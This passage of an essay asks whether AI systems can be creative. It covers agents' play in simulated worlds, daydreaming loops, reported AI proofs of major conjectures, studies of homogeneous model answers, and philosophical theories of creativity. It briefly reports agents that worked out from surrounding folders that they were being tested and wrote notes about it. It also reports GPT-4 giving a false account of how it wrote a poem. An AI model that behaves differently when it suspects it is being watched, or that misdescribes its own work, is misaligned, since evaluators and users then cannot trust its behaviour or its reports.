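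A very small amount of outside input can make a large difference. Anthropic also sent Mythos Preview the word "hi" over and over, and the model often wrote serial stories that ran for dozens of turns, each with its own cast. In one, eleven animals from a land called Hi-topia set out to confront a villain named Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. As with the couplet about Ben the cat, nobody had asked for a story. The same model that repeated itself with its own copy was inventive with a user who contributed almost nothing, perhaps because each "hi" raised the count, giving it something new to mark.

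Larger groups of agents may be able to build on one another's inventions. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which language-model agents gather energy, reproduce and die, and can leave behind written objects that others read and modify. The researchers report that the agents divided labour, attempted to form governments and produced families of texts that developed from one another. But the agents had to gather energy to survive, so the experiment is better evidence of how they invent under pressure than of what they do at leisure.

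### Is it play?

A file in the island agents' workspace described them as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, so an agent that built towers and tried out sports was arguably following instructions. The MIT team therefore ran five more agents without the file and with much shorter general instructions, and found no clear difference in the range of things they did. The GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents had the file but did far less, so the file can't be the main explanation.

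Even in those five runs, the agents had some encouragement, because the notes files still contained instructions to record techniques and to mark hypotheses with the evidence for them. These instructions suggest experiments, but not activities like bowling. The files also included an instruction to correct a belief as soon as it was disproved, so Agent 10 was partly following instructions when it cancelled its juggling record. The team compared only the kinds of activity the agents recorded, so these five may have played less than the others without the comparison showing it.

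The scoring is another weak point. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the activities, including those of agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and a later Claude model rated the episodes of play. The researchers sensibly removed the models' names from the transcripts that the judge compared, and told it to count only what an agent did on the island, not what it wrote about itself. But each agent's score was the sum of its episodes, so Opus's fivefold lead over Haiku may partly reflect how much it did rather than how playful it was when it did something.

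AI judges can also disagree widely. When Szeider asked all six models to rate how much experience each agent had, from 1 for none to 10 for a full human mind, the same history could get a 1 from one model and a 9 from another. Rating whether an agent invented a rule is easier than rating its inner life, but human judges would still make the results on play more convincing.

The most important objection is that the agents may only be imitating people. Human writing includes many stories of castaways who build shelters, name the hills and hold small ceremonies. A model that has learned to continue such stories might behave like a castaway when told that it is a being living in its own world, because that is how the stories usually go. Basketball, Orion and memorials all come from human culture. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation of the patterns in his runs.

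A model may also recognise that it is in an experiment. In early trials on the island, before the MIT team blocked access to the rest of the computer, some agents worked this out from the surrounding folders and began writing notes about what the experiment was testing. An agent that guesses researchers are studying free behaviour could produce such behaviour for that reason.

The MIT team replies that replaying memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the agents acted in a world that didn't exist when the model was trained and learned things there that helped them later. This is a good answer to the claim that the agents were reciting. Agent 9 could not have learned from any text how to wear the ring. It did so by leaving the ring where the island returns anyone who falls off the edge, then walking off the edge.

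An agent's discoveries are only weak evidence against the claim that it was imitating how people explore. An actor who plays an explorer on a real island may find a real cave, but that doesn't show he was curious. Models can also learn to explore from human examples and then explore well in places no human has described.

Behaviour can be both imitation and play. Children learn most of their games by copying other people, and a girl who makes a hoop out of a coat hanger because she has seen basketball on television is still playing. Burghardt's criteria for play concern what an animal does and under what conditions, regardless of where it got the idea. Imitation is a stronger objection to conclusions about what lies behind the behaviour, such as enjoyment or boredom, because a model could have learned to write "I'm bored" from people who were bored.

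The differences between models also limit what imitation can explain. All of these models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, but one drew constellations while another tidied its files. Learning from people evidently makes playful behaviour possible but not inevitable. This weakens the reproduction claim, at least if it covers machines that are like us only in having learned from human writing.

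The pure-purpose claim is harder to test in this way, because an LLM does nothing until it receives some text. A message that tells an agent to do whatever it wants is still a request to do something, and engineers have trained these models to satisfy requests. Compliance could explain why Agent 9 did something, but not why it chose bowling, since resting would have complied just as well and the GPT-5.5 agents rested more.

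Most of the play on the island also clearly had an aim. The agents usually announced a project and then carried it out, and Agent 12 chose its drawings by checking which shapes were missing from a list. The behaviour that looked most aimless was in the office study, where agents reread the same files until their turns ran out, and this produced nothing original.

Agent 1's behavior came closest to that of the woman who found a snail in her spiral. Near the end of its twenty-second hour, it came across 25 blocks that its earlier throws of the rock had scattered over a plain. It had not arranged them, but it called them an "accidental stone forest". The next reset would clear them away, so it took a last walk among them and threw one into the sky. It still planned the walk in advance, as a route with four points.

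## Can AI built for tasks make original discoveries?

Language models answer a prompt and stop, and they rarely get time to think without a task. In his 2025 essay *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern Branwen suggested that this might be why they had never made a major discovery. He was responding to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had asked why models with so much knowledge had apparently not produced a single breakthrough. Tens of millions of people had used them seriously since 2022, so Branwen thought there ought to be at least a few examples.

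He offers two possible reasons. The first is that a model's weights stay fixed after training. He compares this to amnesia, and he knows of nobody unable to form new memories who has produced a major new idea. The second is that a model does nothing between tasks, whereas a person's brain keeps working in the background, perhaps through the default mode network, and occasionally produces a thought unrelated to what she is doing.

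Branwen got the idea for the essay this way, while writing about the aesthetics of video games. Like the diaries of writers and physicists, his account shows when an idea came but not what produced it. With a machine, though, engineers can add the missing part and see whether it helps.

### A loop for daydreaming

The part Branwen proposes is a program that runs in the background and repeats five steps.

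1. Draw two items at random from a store of facts, notes or documents.
2. Ask a language model to look for a link between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy or a problem they share.
3. Ask a critic, which can be the same model with different instructions, to score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. If the scores are high enough, add the new idea to the store.
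5. Go back to step 1.

Combining two items at a time is probably enough, because the loop can later combine a stored link with a third item. The loop is also unlikely to run out of pairs soon, since a store of 1,000 items contains 499,500 different pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2), and each new idea forms another pair with every item already there.

The loop depends on the generator-verifier gap, meaning that recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. Most people can laugh at a pun they would never have thought of. So a model that rarely produces a good idea might still be able to pick the good ones out of a long list of its own attempts.

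But the critic would have to be very accurate. Suppose one pair in 10,000 leads to a good idea, and the critic recognises every good idea but also accepts 1 percent of the bad ones. After trying all 499,500 pairs, the loop would have stored about 50 good ideas and 5,000 bad ones, and it would then start combining the bad ones with each other. Branwen sees this danger and wonders whether someone outside the loop should review its ideas before it saves them.

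Most of the computing would go to waste even with a perfect critic. Branwen guesses, based on human daydreaming, that the process could make a model up to twenty times as expensive to use, so an answer that now costs five cents might cost a dollar. Few users would pay that for an occasional insight, especially if most of the ideas were puns. He expects AI companies to pay this "daydreaming tax" themselves and use the best ideas to train smaller, cheaper models.

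Branwen calls this daydreaming, but the loop has a clear purpose. It draws pairs without targeting a particular problem in order to find ideas that the critic will score highly. In Campbell's terms, this is blind variation with selection. A defender of the pure-purpose claim could therefore accept the whole design.

### Three proofs

Patel's question was fair in 2025, but by the end of 2026 AI had proved several results that mathematicians had sought for decades.

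On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An invariant subspace is a line, or a larger flat space, that a transformation carries into itself, just as a globe's spin leaves its axis in place. In a finite number of dimensions, every linear transformation has one if we allow complex numbers. The problem is whether this is still true in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, a kind of space that physicists often use.

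Claude's paper proves that it isn't. It constructs a bounded transformation, meaning one that can't stretch anything by more than a fixed factor, whose only closed invariant subspaces are the trivial ones (the single point zero and the entire space).

Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) reports that an internal research model found the proof on 14 November. Nine days earlier, while already working on the problem, the model had read a construction that OpenAI published in October for an easier version. Both constructions build a transformation from blocks, but OpenAI's keeps the blocks separate, while Claude's joins copies of the same block with small disturbances.

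OpenAI's models had meanwhile proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. A wave can form a sharp peak when its parts arrive at one place together, as light does under a magnifying glass. According to the conjecture, even extreme focusing is so brief that the wave is much milder at a typical moment.

It also implies the Kakeya conjecture, which sets a minimum on the space a thin pencil sweeps out while pointing in every direction. Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025) reports that Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the conjecture in three dimensions, after some of the best living mathematicians had failed to do so over five decades. OpenAI's proof covers every number of dimensions. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), its key step is a new auxiliary equation that the model constructed for the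 proof.

In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. WGCU's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

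In all three cases, the model was given a problem that was already famous, rather than coming across one while idle. If these results are breakthroughs, then a machine can make one by working on what it was asked to do.

### How original are the proofs?

Some mathematicians doubt that AI's proofs are very creative. After OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, in September, La Nación's *Si la IA resuelve por sí sola problemas complejos* collected reactions. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford said that AI lets people prove more but doesn't widen the range of ideas they can explore, and he saw no creative leap. Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern was astonished by the result but pointed out that the model had followed an approach mathematicians had been developing for years.

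In October OpenAI released 719 papers with solutions to at least 372 more open problems. Mathematicians said much the same about these papers, which they found brought no surprising ideas and opened no new lines of research, according to Infobae's *El avance matemático de la IA empuja a la ciencia* (2026). Luis Martínez-Zoroa, an expert on Navier–Stokes, called the model's 166-page paper on that problem a sort of Frankenstein made from different pieces of research.

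In Boden's scheme, a proof that combines existing research shows combinational creativity, and many human proofs would too. These judgements also came before the proofs of local smoothing and the Riemann hypothesis, so we can't use them to judge how original those proofs are. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who checked the Riemann proof on his own computer, says in Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher* that it builds on decades of research but mathematicians will spend years studying it.

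The experts were more impressed by an earlier result. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this belief by finding an infinite family of better arrangements. The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI had been testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

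The solution needed tools from a distant field of mathematics, The Decoder reports. Fields Medalist Tim Gowers said he would have accepted it "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*. Branwen wanted the daydreaming loop to find this kind of link between remote fields, but the model found this one while trying to solve a problem.

Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that belief in the conjecture probably kept people from finding a counterexample. She thinks the experts who gathered to study the model's answer would have found one if they had spent the same time looking for it.

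The history of the invariant subspace problem is similar in that mathematicians tried to prove a statement we now know is false. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof in 2013 that every transformation of the relevant kind has an invariant subspace, but withdrew it after somebody found a gap. Per Enflo announced another proof in 2023. Sutherland suggests in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that a problem's reputation for being hard is a further obstacle, because people then spend less time on it.

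If Wood and Sutherland are right, people in such cases needed a different goal, or more time on the one they had. A daydream might have led someone to look for a counterexample, but so might a policy of regularly setting aside time to try to disprove what everyone believes.

### Wandering inside a search

A search with a purpose can still involve a lot of seemingly aimless trial and error. Alpöge called his attempt on the Riemann hypothesis a "stream-of-consciousness jaunt", and his work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages. Nobody could have planned all those pages, and many presumably led nowhere.

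In July 2026 the mathematician Alpöge announced that the AI model Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an almost 90-year-old claim about when certain functions can be reversed. Another mathematician, Andrew Blumberg, was not very impressed. He says in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* that there are a lot of polynomials, the kind of formula involved, and that checking them all is hard for people but not for machines.

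If Claude found the formula mainly by trying many candidates, it was searching blindly but with a purpose, like the person with the padlock. Its failed attempts would not count as seemingly purposeless thought, because they served that purpose.

A search can also turn up something nobody was looking for. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. Earlier in 2026, a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to seriously attempt to prove it. Claude failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the model unexpectedly improved a longstanding result about the share of zeros that must lie on the line.

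Claude's first responses expressed doubt about this finding, and it reached the final result only after some encouraging prompts. An unplanned discovery can easily go to waste if nobody recognises it. On Picbreeder, similarly, the car appeared because Stanley noticed that the alien's eyes looked like wheels. (Three months later, the proof that all the zeros lie on the line made Claude's partial result obsolete.)

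So Branwen was wrong if he meant that a model must daydream before it can make a breakthrough. But his essay also makes a narrower claim, that daydreaming finds things nobody would know to ask for. Proofs of famous conjectures don't test this claim, because people already knew to ask about them. They had been asking about the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that AI would soon sweep through conjectures by the thousand, but working through existing conjectures is very different from thinking of new ones.

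Tao also complains that a model focuses only on the goal, solving the problem without the lessons and new perspectives people would have gained along the way. Mathematicians often invent tools while working on a problem, and some turn out to be useful elsewhere. Sixteenth-century mathematicians considered imaginary numbers useless, but electrical engineers now rely on them. The equation in OpenAI's proof of local smoothing shows that a model can also invent a tool while solving a problem. It is too early to know whether anyone will find another use for the equation.

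The laboratories may already use something like Branwen's loop. He expected them to run it privately and train other models on the results. If they do, a model that never daydreamed might have learned from one that did. Mathematicians complain about the laboratories' secrecy in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and many of the published proofs are almost impossible for people to follow. But Anthropic released detailed transcripts of Claude's work on the zeros, which are more useful than the finished proof for studying how a model gets its ideas.

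### When nobody can check the answer

A model that can check its steps in the proof-checking program Lean can make thousands of bad guesses, because Lean will reject them. No such program exists for deciding whether a research question is interesting or a poem is good.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected leading agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve. The rejections fit Branwen's picture, but they don't show that daydreaming is what the agents lack, because an agent might generate plenty of research ideas and choose a poor one.

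Language models also tend to give similar answers to open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 such requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They measured the similarity of the answers with software that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Two texts with almost the same meaning score close to 1, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

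The researchers found that a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba produced the same nine words, beginning "Empower Your Journey". When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group wrote that it is a weaver.

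These figures overstate how similar the answers are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues point out that any two sensible answers to the same request will be fairly similar. They found that even answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored between 0.70 and 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two or three times as often, so there is still some excess similarity, but much less than the first comparison suggests.

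They also asked each of 15 newer models for 50 metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 percent. Other metaphors included pickpockets, glaciers and candles, and some answers offered several. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

A more serious gap in the evidence is that neither team knows how often people would choose the river, which has been a common metaphor for time since ancient Greece. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online for answers, but gave up because they suspected most of the answers came from language models.

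Models give more varied answers when asked to. Schaeffer and colleagues told them, for instance, to write as a poet known for startling images. The most common idea for each topic then made up, on average, about 35 percent of the answers the researchers could classify, down from 48 percent. The effective number of different ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance.

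Language models can also do well on tests of divergent thinking, as Sato notes in *ReMIND* (2026). This is consistent with the evidence that their answers tend to be alike, because such tests often reward answers that few people give. A model could give a thousand users the same unusual use for a brick and score highly every time. A thousand people would presumably come up with more uses between them, even if most scored lower.

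People's stray thoughts differ partly because their memories do. Copies of a model start from the same weights, so if they also get the same prompt, their answers can differ only because words are chosen partly at random. Branwen's loop would give each copy a different pair of ideas to start from, which might make their answers more varied.

### Loops that people have built

Engineers have begun to build systems of this kind. *Dreaming Is Not a Bug* (2026) describes a design for AI companions that would generate strange, dreamlike stories overnight or in other idle periods. The program would relax its usual fact-checking while generating these stories, and would never generate them during a conversation, so that the invented material could not get into its answers.

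Sato's ReMIND, named after REM sleep, is closer to Branwen's loop. It gives a model two concepts, such as the periodic table and tarot cards, and asks for a comparison or a new idea about them. A "wake" stage produces a conventional answer as a baseline. A "dream" stage answers the same request at a higher temperature setting, which makes unlikely words more probable. A judge then picks the most novel idea in the dream answer, if it finds one, and the first model writes it up clearly.

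The dream stage tended to raise novelty, and selecting and rewriting the ideas could raise it further. But only some runs produced good ideas. With some combinations of models and settings, the judge rejected more than half the dreams, mostly because it found no new idea in them. Another AI model, GPT-5.2, scored the results for novelty, coherence and relevance, so we don't know whether a person would have found any of them useful.

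Unlike Branwen's loop, ReMIND also relied on Sato to choose the pairs of concepts, and it doesn't save its ideas for later use.

In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) tested small models that had learned only to predict text, without giving them a task. He started each with a single opening sentence, such as one about a baker whose loaves never add up, and in most tests didn't let it stop writing. Within a few hundred words, the models usually began repeating themselves or producing boilerplate such as website footers.

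He revived them with an elaborate system modelled on the brain networks that psychologists associate with creativity. It monitored the text for promising moments, judged what the model wrote and returned to earlier themes. He then removed the parts one by one and found that two simple ones produced nearly all of the effect. One made recently used words less likely. The other interrupted the model every few hundred words with the start of a new subject, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name".

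On a scale from 0 to 10, an AI judge rated passages with interruptions 1.2 to 1.4 points higher for surprise and 0.7 to 0.9 points higher for connecting distant ideas than passages in which the program only discouraged repetition. Interrupting on a timer worked as well as interrupting when the system detected a promising moment. Like the word "hi" in Anthropic's tests, the interruptions contained very little information, but the model still wrote something less predictable.

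The first version of the experiment made the effect look larger. Ono Filho had rotated through four interrupting sentences, and when one came up again, the models often copied what they had written after it before. The judge saw only part of the text at a time, so it mistook the copies for surprising new turns and clever connections. A critic in a daydreaming loop could make the same mistake, and the loop would then store an old idea as a new one.

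The surprising passages also never added up to a coherent whole. Each document read like a series of fresh starts.

Ono Filho then tried the interruptions on a problem where results can be checked reliably. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program has to fit them into as few bins as possible. The model wrote rules for choosing a bin, and a computer measured how well each rule worked. With interruptions, the model produced three to four times as many different working rules, but the best of these was no better than the best rule it had found without interruptions.

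## Is it creativity if the machine means nothing by it?

On 9 June 1949 the British brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a lecture called *The Mind of Mechanical Man*. He said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could produce poetry or music out of "thoughts and emotions felt", and not by chance. It would also have to know that it had written the piece. Jefferson did not believe that any mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused.

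A machine could meet part of this demand and fail the rest. For example, a chess program doesn't choose its moves at random, but few people think it enjoys winning.

*Thought experiments in the Jefferson-Turing controversy* (García, 2024) reads many of Alan Turing's arguments as replies to Jefferson. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) pointed out that the only way to be certain a machine thinks is to be that machine and feel oneself thinking. We can't be certain that other people think either, but we politely assume that they do. Turing expected Jefferson to accept a test by conversation rather than conclude that he alone had a mind.

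The test could be something like an oral exam. Turing imagined a machine that had written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. When an examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine an easy contrivance if it could keep answering like this.

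Questioning a poet reveals more about their understanding than the finished poem does, but it may not reveal how the poem came about. In *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, Langland-Hassan describes asking GPT-4 why it had written a twelve-line poem as it did. The model listed its decisions, including an ABAB rhyme scheme, but the poem rhymed AABB.

The exam also can't settle whether the machine feels anything. *Can Machines Think*, an early reply to Turing in the journal *Philosophy*, recalls an older point that even if a parrot argued like a man, we would hesitate to say it had conscious thought. Turing granted that consciousness is mysterious, but he didn't think we had to solve the mystery before deciding whether machines can think.

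### Accidents, praise and prizes

Philosophers who deny that machines are creative often require intention, rather than the feeling Jefferson required. Berys Gaut imagines someone who walks through a studio and knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful, original painting. He says that neither this person nor an oyster that makes a pearl is creative. In his view, creative people produce new and valuable things by exercising choice, evaluation, understanding and judgement.

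*Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) calls the general requirement the Intentional Agency Condition. Under this condition, a creative agent must be able to act on goals it consciously represents and desires.

Dustin Stokes and Elliot Paul defend the condition by pointing out that "creative" is a term of praise. If a snowboarder's tracks happen to make a pleasing pattern when seen from above, we don't praise her for the pattern, because she didn't mean to make it.

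A stricter view would require people to create for its own sake to count as creative. The philosopher Matthew Kieran requires this only for what he calls exemplary creativity, and he cites psychological research in support. In one 1973 experiment, children made less creative drawings when researchers offered them a prize. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a later study in which students wrote more creative titles for short stories when they could earn money. And one historian argues that Polish codebreakers broke Germany's Enigma code before the French did because they were more afraid of a German invasion.

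Gaut adds that even if prizes usually harmed creativity, that would be a causal fact and wouldn't make love of the work part of what "creative" means. Someone who paints only for fame can still be creative, whereas someone who gives to charity only to look good isn't generous. This seems right, and it helps the pure-purpose claim, because a machine could do everything as a means to its goals and still be creative by Gaut's standard, provided it understood what it was doing.

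### Brainard's carpenters

In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard argues that creativity also requires curiosity. She compares two carpenters who each build a beautiful dollhouse. One follows a plan from a library book. The other starts with only a vague idea of the house, tries things out, and ends up with features she could not have foreseen. Brainard thinks only the second carpenter is creative, because that carpenter is finding something out.

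Brainard concludes from this that creative people always gain something like knowledge or understanding. They must also act as agents, and it would be odd if their aims were unrelated to what they gained. So they must be motivated, at least in part, to find things out, which is what Brainard means by curiosity.

Brainard applied this to the models of 2023 and deliberately made no claims about later ones. ChatGPT wrote her a funny sonnet about cheese. The sonnet was no accident, but that doesn't show that ChatGPT intended it. A houseplant's growth towards a window is no accident either, yet the plant doesn't intend it. She also thinks a creative work reveals what its maker stands for, and nobody would conclude from the sonnet that ChatGPT loves cheese.

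That last point is weaker than it looks, because a comic poet who hates cheese could write the same sonnet for a fee. Brainard could reply that the poem would still reveal the poet's commitment to a good joke. She would then have to show that ChatGPT lacked a similar commitment, and its indifference to cheese doesn't show that.

Brainard says that an AI model pursues nothing "unless it has been told to". When she gave ChatGPT a chance to show curiosity, its reply was that it had no preferences. That reply is poor evidence, because companies influence how their models describe themselves. Langland-Hassan notes that they build in safeguards to discourage users from thinking the models are conscious.

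Brainard's claim about behaviour is also dated. The agents on the MIT island ran experiments that nobody had requested, so "told to" would now have to include being told to do whatever they like. But she also says that it doesn't matter to a model whether it learns anything, and no number of such experiments can refute that.

Her condition is also hard to apply to some people, such as Paul MacCready, who built his aircraft for the prize money. If it counts as curiosity to want knowledge as a means to something else, then a machine that explores to gain reward is arguably curious. If it doesn't, MacCready was creative only if he also enjoyed the problem for its own sake. Perhaps he did, but the aircraft would seem no less creative if he hadn't.

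Curiosity is easier to reconcile with idle thought than a definite intention is. Brainard quotes the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, who says curiosity can involve "simply looking for no particular reason" to see what is around the corner. Someone can do that without any idea of what she will find or what use it might be.

### Judging the result

The simplest way to avoid these difficulties is to ignore the maker. The psychologist Teresa Amabile holds that judges shouldn't need to know where a product came from to call it creative. They need only find it new for its field and suitable for its task. By this standard, a machine's proof or poem is as creative as an identical one by a person, regardless of how or why it was made.

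Amabile's rule also counts the spilled paint as creative. It works well for comparing products, but we can't use it to tell whether someone who made one was creative or lucky.

Many people care who made a thing. In Moruzzi's 2019 survey, 90 percent of respondents said they would rather buy a painting by a person than one by an AI. This needn't mean they thought AI couldn't be creative, since just over half said it could. When respondents didn't know which works came from an AI, 41 percent called the human painting creative or very creative, and 29 percent said the same of the AI painting. For music, the figures were 35 percent for the human piece and 20 percent for the AI piece. Because the survey included only one AI work of each kind, these figures are weak evidence about AI in general and no evidence about today's AI.

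Moruzzi was more interested in what the respondents thought AI lacked. To reach AGI, researchers were already trying to give machines some of these qualities, such as intuition, flexibility and the ability to judge their own work. Moruzzi concludes that creativity is a crucial part of general intelligence.

But respondents also wanted personality, experience and feelings. One wrote that only someone who has tasted sadness can know how to express it. Moruzzi therefore tentatively suggests that people might refuse to call even an AGI creative. If so, a machine could do everything creative people do and they still wouldn't call it creative. We could learn something from their refusal about how people use the word, but not what the machine could do or whether its mind ever wandered.

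Pearson and colleagues think usage is moving the other way. They found that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books since about 2017, and in news articles too. They admit that some of those writers may be denying that AI is creative. Others may only mean software for designers.

### Ideas that come unbidden

Albert Einstein was sitting in the patent office in Bern when it occurred to him that a person in free fall would not feel his own weight. The thought startled him and led him toward his theory of gravitation. The songwriter Paul Simon says he tries not to think about what a song should say, because when he does, the lines are predictable. Neil Young stops writing as soon as he notices himself thinking, and starts again when an idea comes unexpectedly.

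People may embellish such stories, but the difficulty they raise would exist without them. Nobody can intend to have a particular new idea, because intending it would require already having it. This is as true of a physicist at her desk as of one on a bus. Gaut comes close to this point when he requires creative people to start out partly ignorant.

Anyone who says that creativity requires intention has to say what the person must intend. If the person must intend the idea itself, then Einstein wasn't creative in that chair, and nobody else has ever had a creative idea either. If the person only has to intend to work on a problem, then Einstein probably qualifies, but a daydreamer who has an idea while not working on anything does not. A language model that writes a sonnet on request is also part of a deliberate project, though the project may be only the user's.

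If creativity doesn't require intention, a daydreamer can be creative, but a machine's lack of intentions doesn't rule out its creativity either. This is awkward for anyone who admires human creativity because it is unplanned but dismisses machines because they mean nothing by what they produce. *Human Creativity and AI* (2025) maintains that intention still has a role even if creativity is mostly subconscious and spontaneous. That may well be true, but intention could play a role in most creative work without being required for all of it.

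Those who drop the requirement need another way to exclude the spilled paint. Langland-Hassan argues that something can be unintended without being a fluke. If you strum a guitar that someone has tuned to a chord, the notes harmonise because of the tuning. Years of experience have tuned Neil Young in a similar way, and training has tuned the connections in a neural network. The spilled paint is excluded because no such tuning produced it.

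Pearson and colleagues think this is nearly right, but they add that one good result could still be luck. They say a creative agent must be able to keep producing new and valuable things, and not at random. We can infer this ability from repeated success or from how someone adapts to obstacles. A stated intention is also good evidence, though not the only kind, because a person who says what she will do and then does it probably wasn't lucky. Emily Brontë wrote only one novel, but *Wuthering Heights* required so many smaller inventions that nobody could take it for a fluke.

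This account explains why intentions seem so important without making them essential, and it is the most convincing of those on offer. Its drawback is that Pearson and colleagues count evolution as creative. Paul and Stokes think calling a sunset creative is nonsense, and some people will feel the same about evolution.

Others object that an ability isn't enough, because we wouldn't call someone creative if they never used it despite plenty of chances. A language model sits idle until somebody types, but it does use the ability when a user gives it the chance, and it has had few other chances.

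### Recognising a good accident

Defenders of intention usually reply that it can come after the idea. An idea may arrive by itself, but a creative person recognizes its promise and develops it. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley described an artist's work as everything between the thought that she may be on to something and the thought that it is finished. During that time, she accepts or rejects each new idea after seeing how it fits with what she already has. The mathematician Henri Poincaré had a famous insight while boarding a bus, but he said that deliberate work comes before and after such insights.

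Suppose the person who spilled the paint sees that the canvas is beautiful and hangs it on a wall. She deserves some credit for her eye, and if she spends a week improving one corner, she deserves credit for that too. But recognising that the rest is beautiful doesn't mean she composed it.

Einstein seems to deserve more credit for his thought in the chair than she does for the spill, because his thought drew on his knowledge of physics, while anyone could have knocked over the paint. So the later work of recognition can't be the only difference between them, and Langland-Hassan's tuning accounts for the rest.

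The repair also does little to explain purposeless creativity. The woman on the telephone drew a spiral while her attention was elsewhere. If recognition makes the drawing creative, it became creative when she saw a shell in the spiral and added a head, but at that point it also stopped being aimless.

If recognising and developing ideas is what matters for creativity, machines can do at least some of it. Pearson and colleagues mention generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures and another classifies pictures as real or generated. The second network's output is used to improve the first during training, but the finished generator normally makes pictures without it. This makes these networks a weaker example than a system that evaluates its own work while producing it.

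A language model that drafts, criticises and revises is a closer match, as is the critic in Branwen's daydreaming loop. In 2023 Brainard pointed out that GPT-4 didn't review its answers unless a user prompted it. Later models do this more on their own, although Claude needed encouragement before it fully developed its unexpected result about the Riemann zeros. One of the island agents came across blocks it had accidentally scattered and treated them as a stone forest.

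To find out whether such criticism matters, we could remove the critic and see whether the work gets worse. If it does, the system is selecting among its ideas in much the way the repair requires of people. Asking the model wouldn't tell us, as GPT-4's invented rhyme scheme shows.

A painter cares whether her picture is good, and perhaps nothing in the machine does. This is a better objection to calling the machine creative than that engineers and human raters supplied the critic's standards, because a painter's standards also come largely from her teachers and from other paintings.

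### Does any of this depend on consciousness?

Whether a machine means anything by what it makes may depend on whether it is conscious. The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel thinks consciousness decides the matter. He compares AI pictures to the faces people see in rocks, which mean nothing because no conscious being made them. Other views of creativity give consciousness a smaller role, or none.

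| View | What the maker needs | Does it depend on consciousness? |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferson | Felt thoughts and emotions | Yes |
| Hoel | A conscious purpose | Yes |
| Gaut | Choice, understanding and judgement | Only if these have to be conscious |
| Brainard | Agency, and learning that matters to the maker | Perhaps, depending on what "matters" means |
| Amabile | A new and suitable product | No |
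| Langland-Hassan | Tuning by experience or training | No |
| Pearson and colleagues | An ability to keep producing new and valuable things | No |

Gaut's row is the most disputed. Pearson and colleagues take him to require conscious intentions, but other philosophers hold that a system can have intentions without consciousness, as long as it is organised around goals. In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues made a similar claim about the torpedo's purpose. The philosopher Tom McClelland observes that defenders of machine creativity can separate intention from consciousness without weakening their position, and that the debate then reaches a stalemate.

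McClelland also argues that we don't know whether AI could be conscious, according to Thought Economics. If he is right, nobody can currently say whether a machine could meet Jefferson's demand. We can still find out whether a machine keeps producing good ideas and can tell them from bad ones.

Consciousness would not be enough for creativity, since the person who knocked over the paint was conscious. Even if we knew whether a machine was conscious, we would not know whether its thoughts ever wander. Gelernter proposed to build a zombie that would drift from one memory to the next without feeling anything, and a conscious machine might think only about its work.

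## What does the answer change for building AI?

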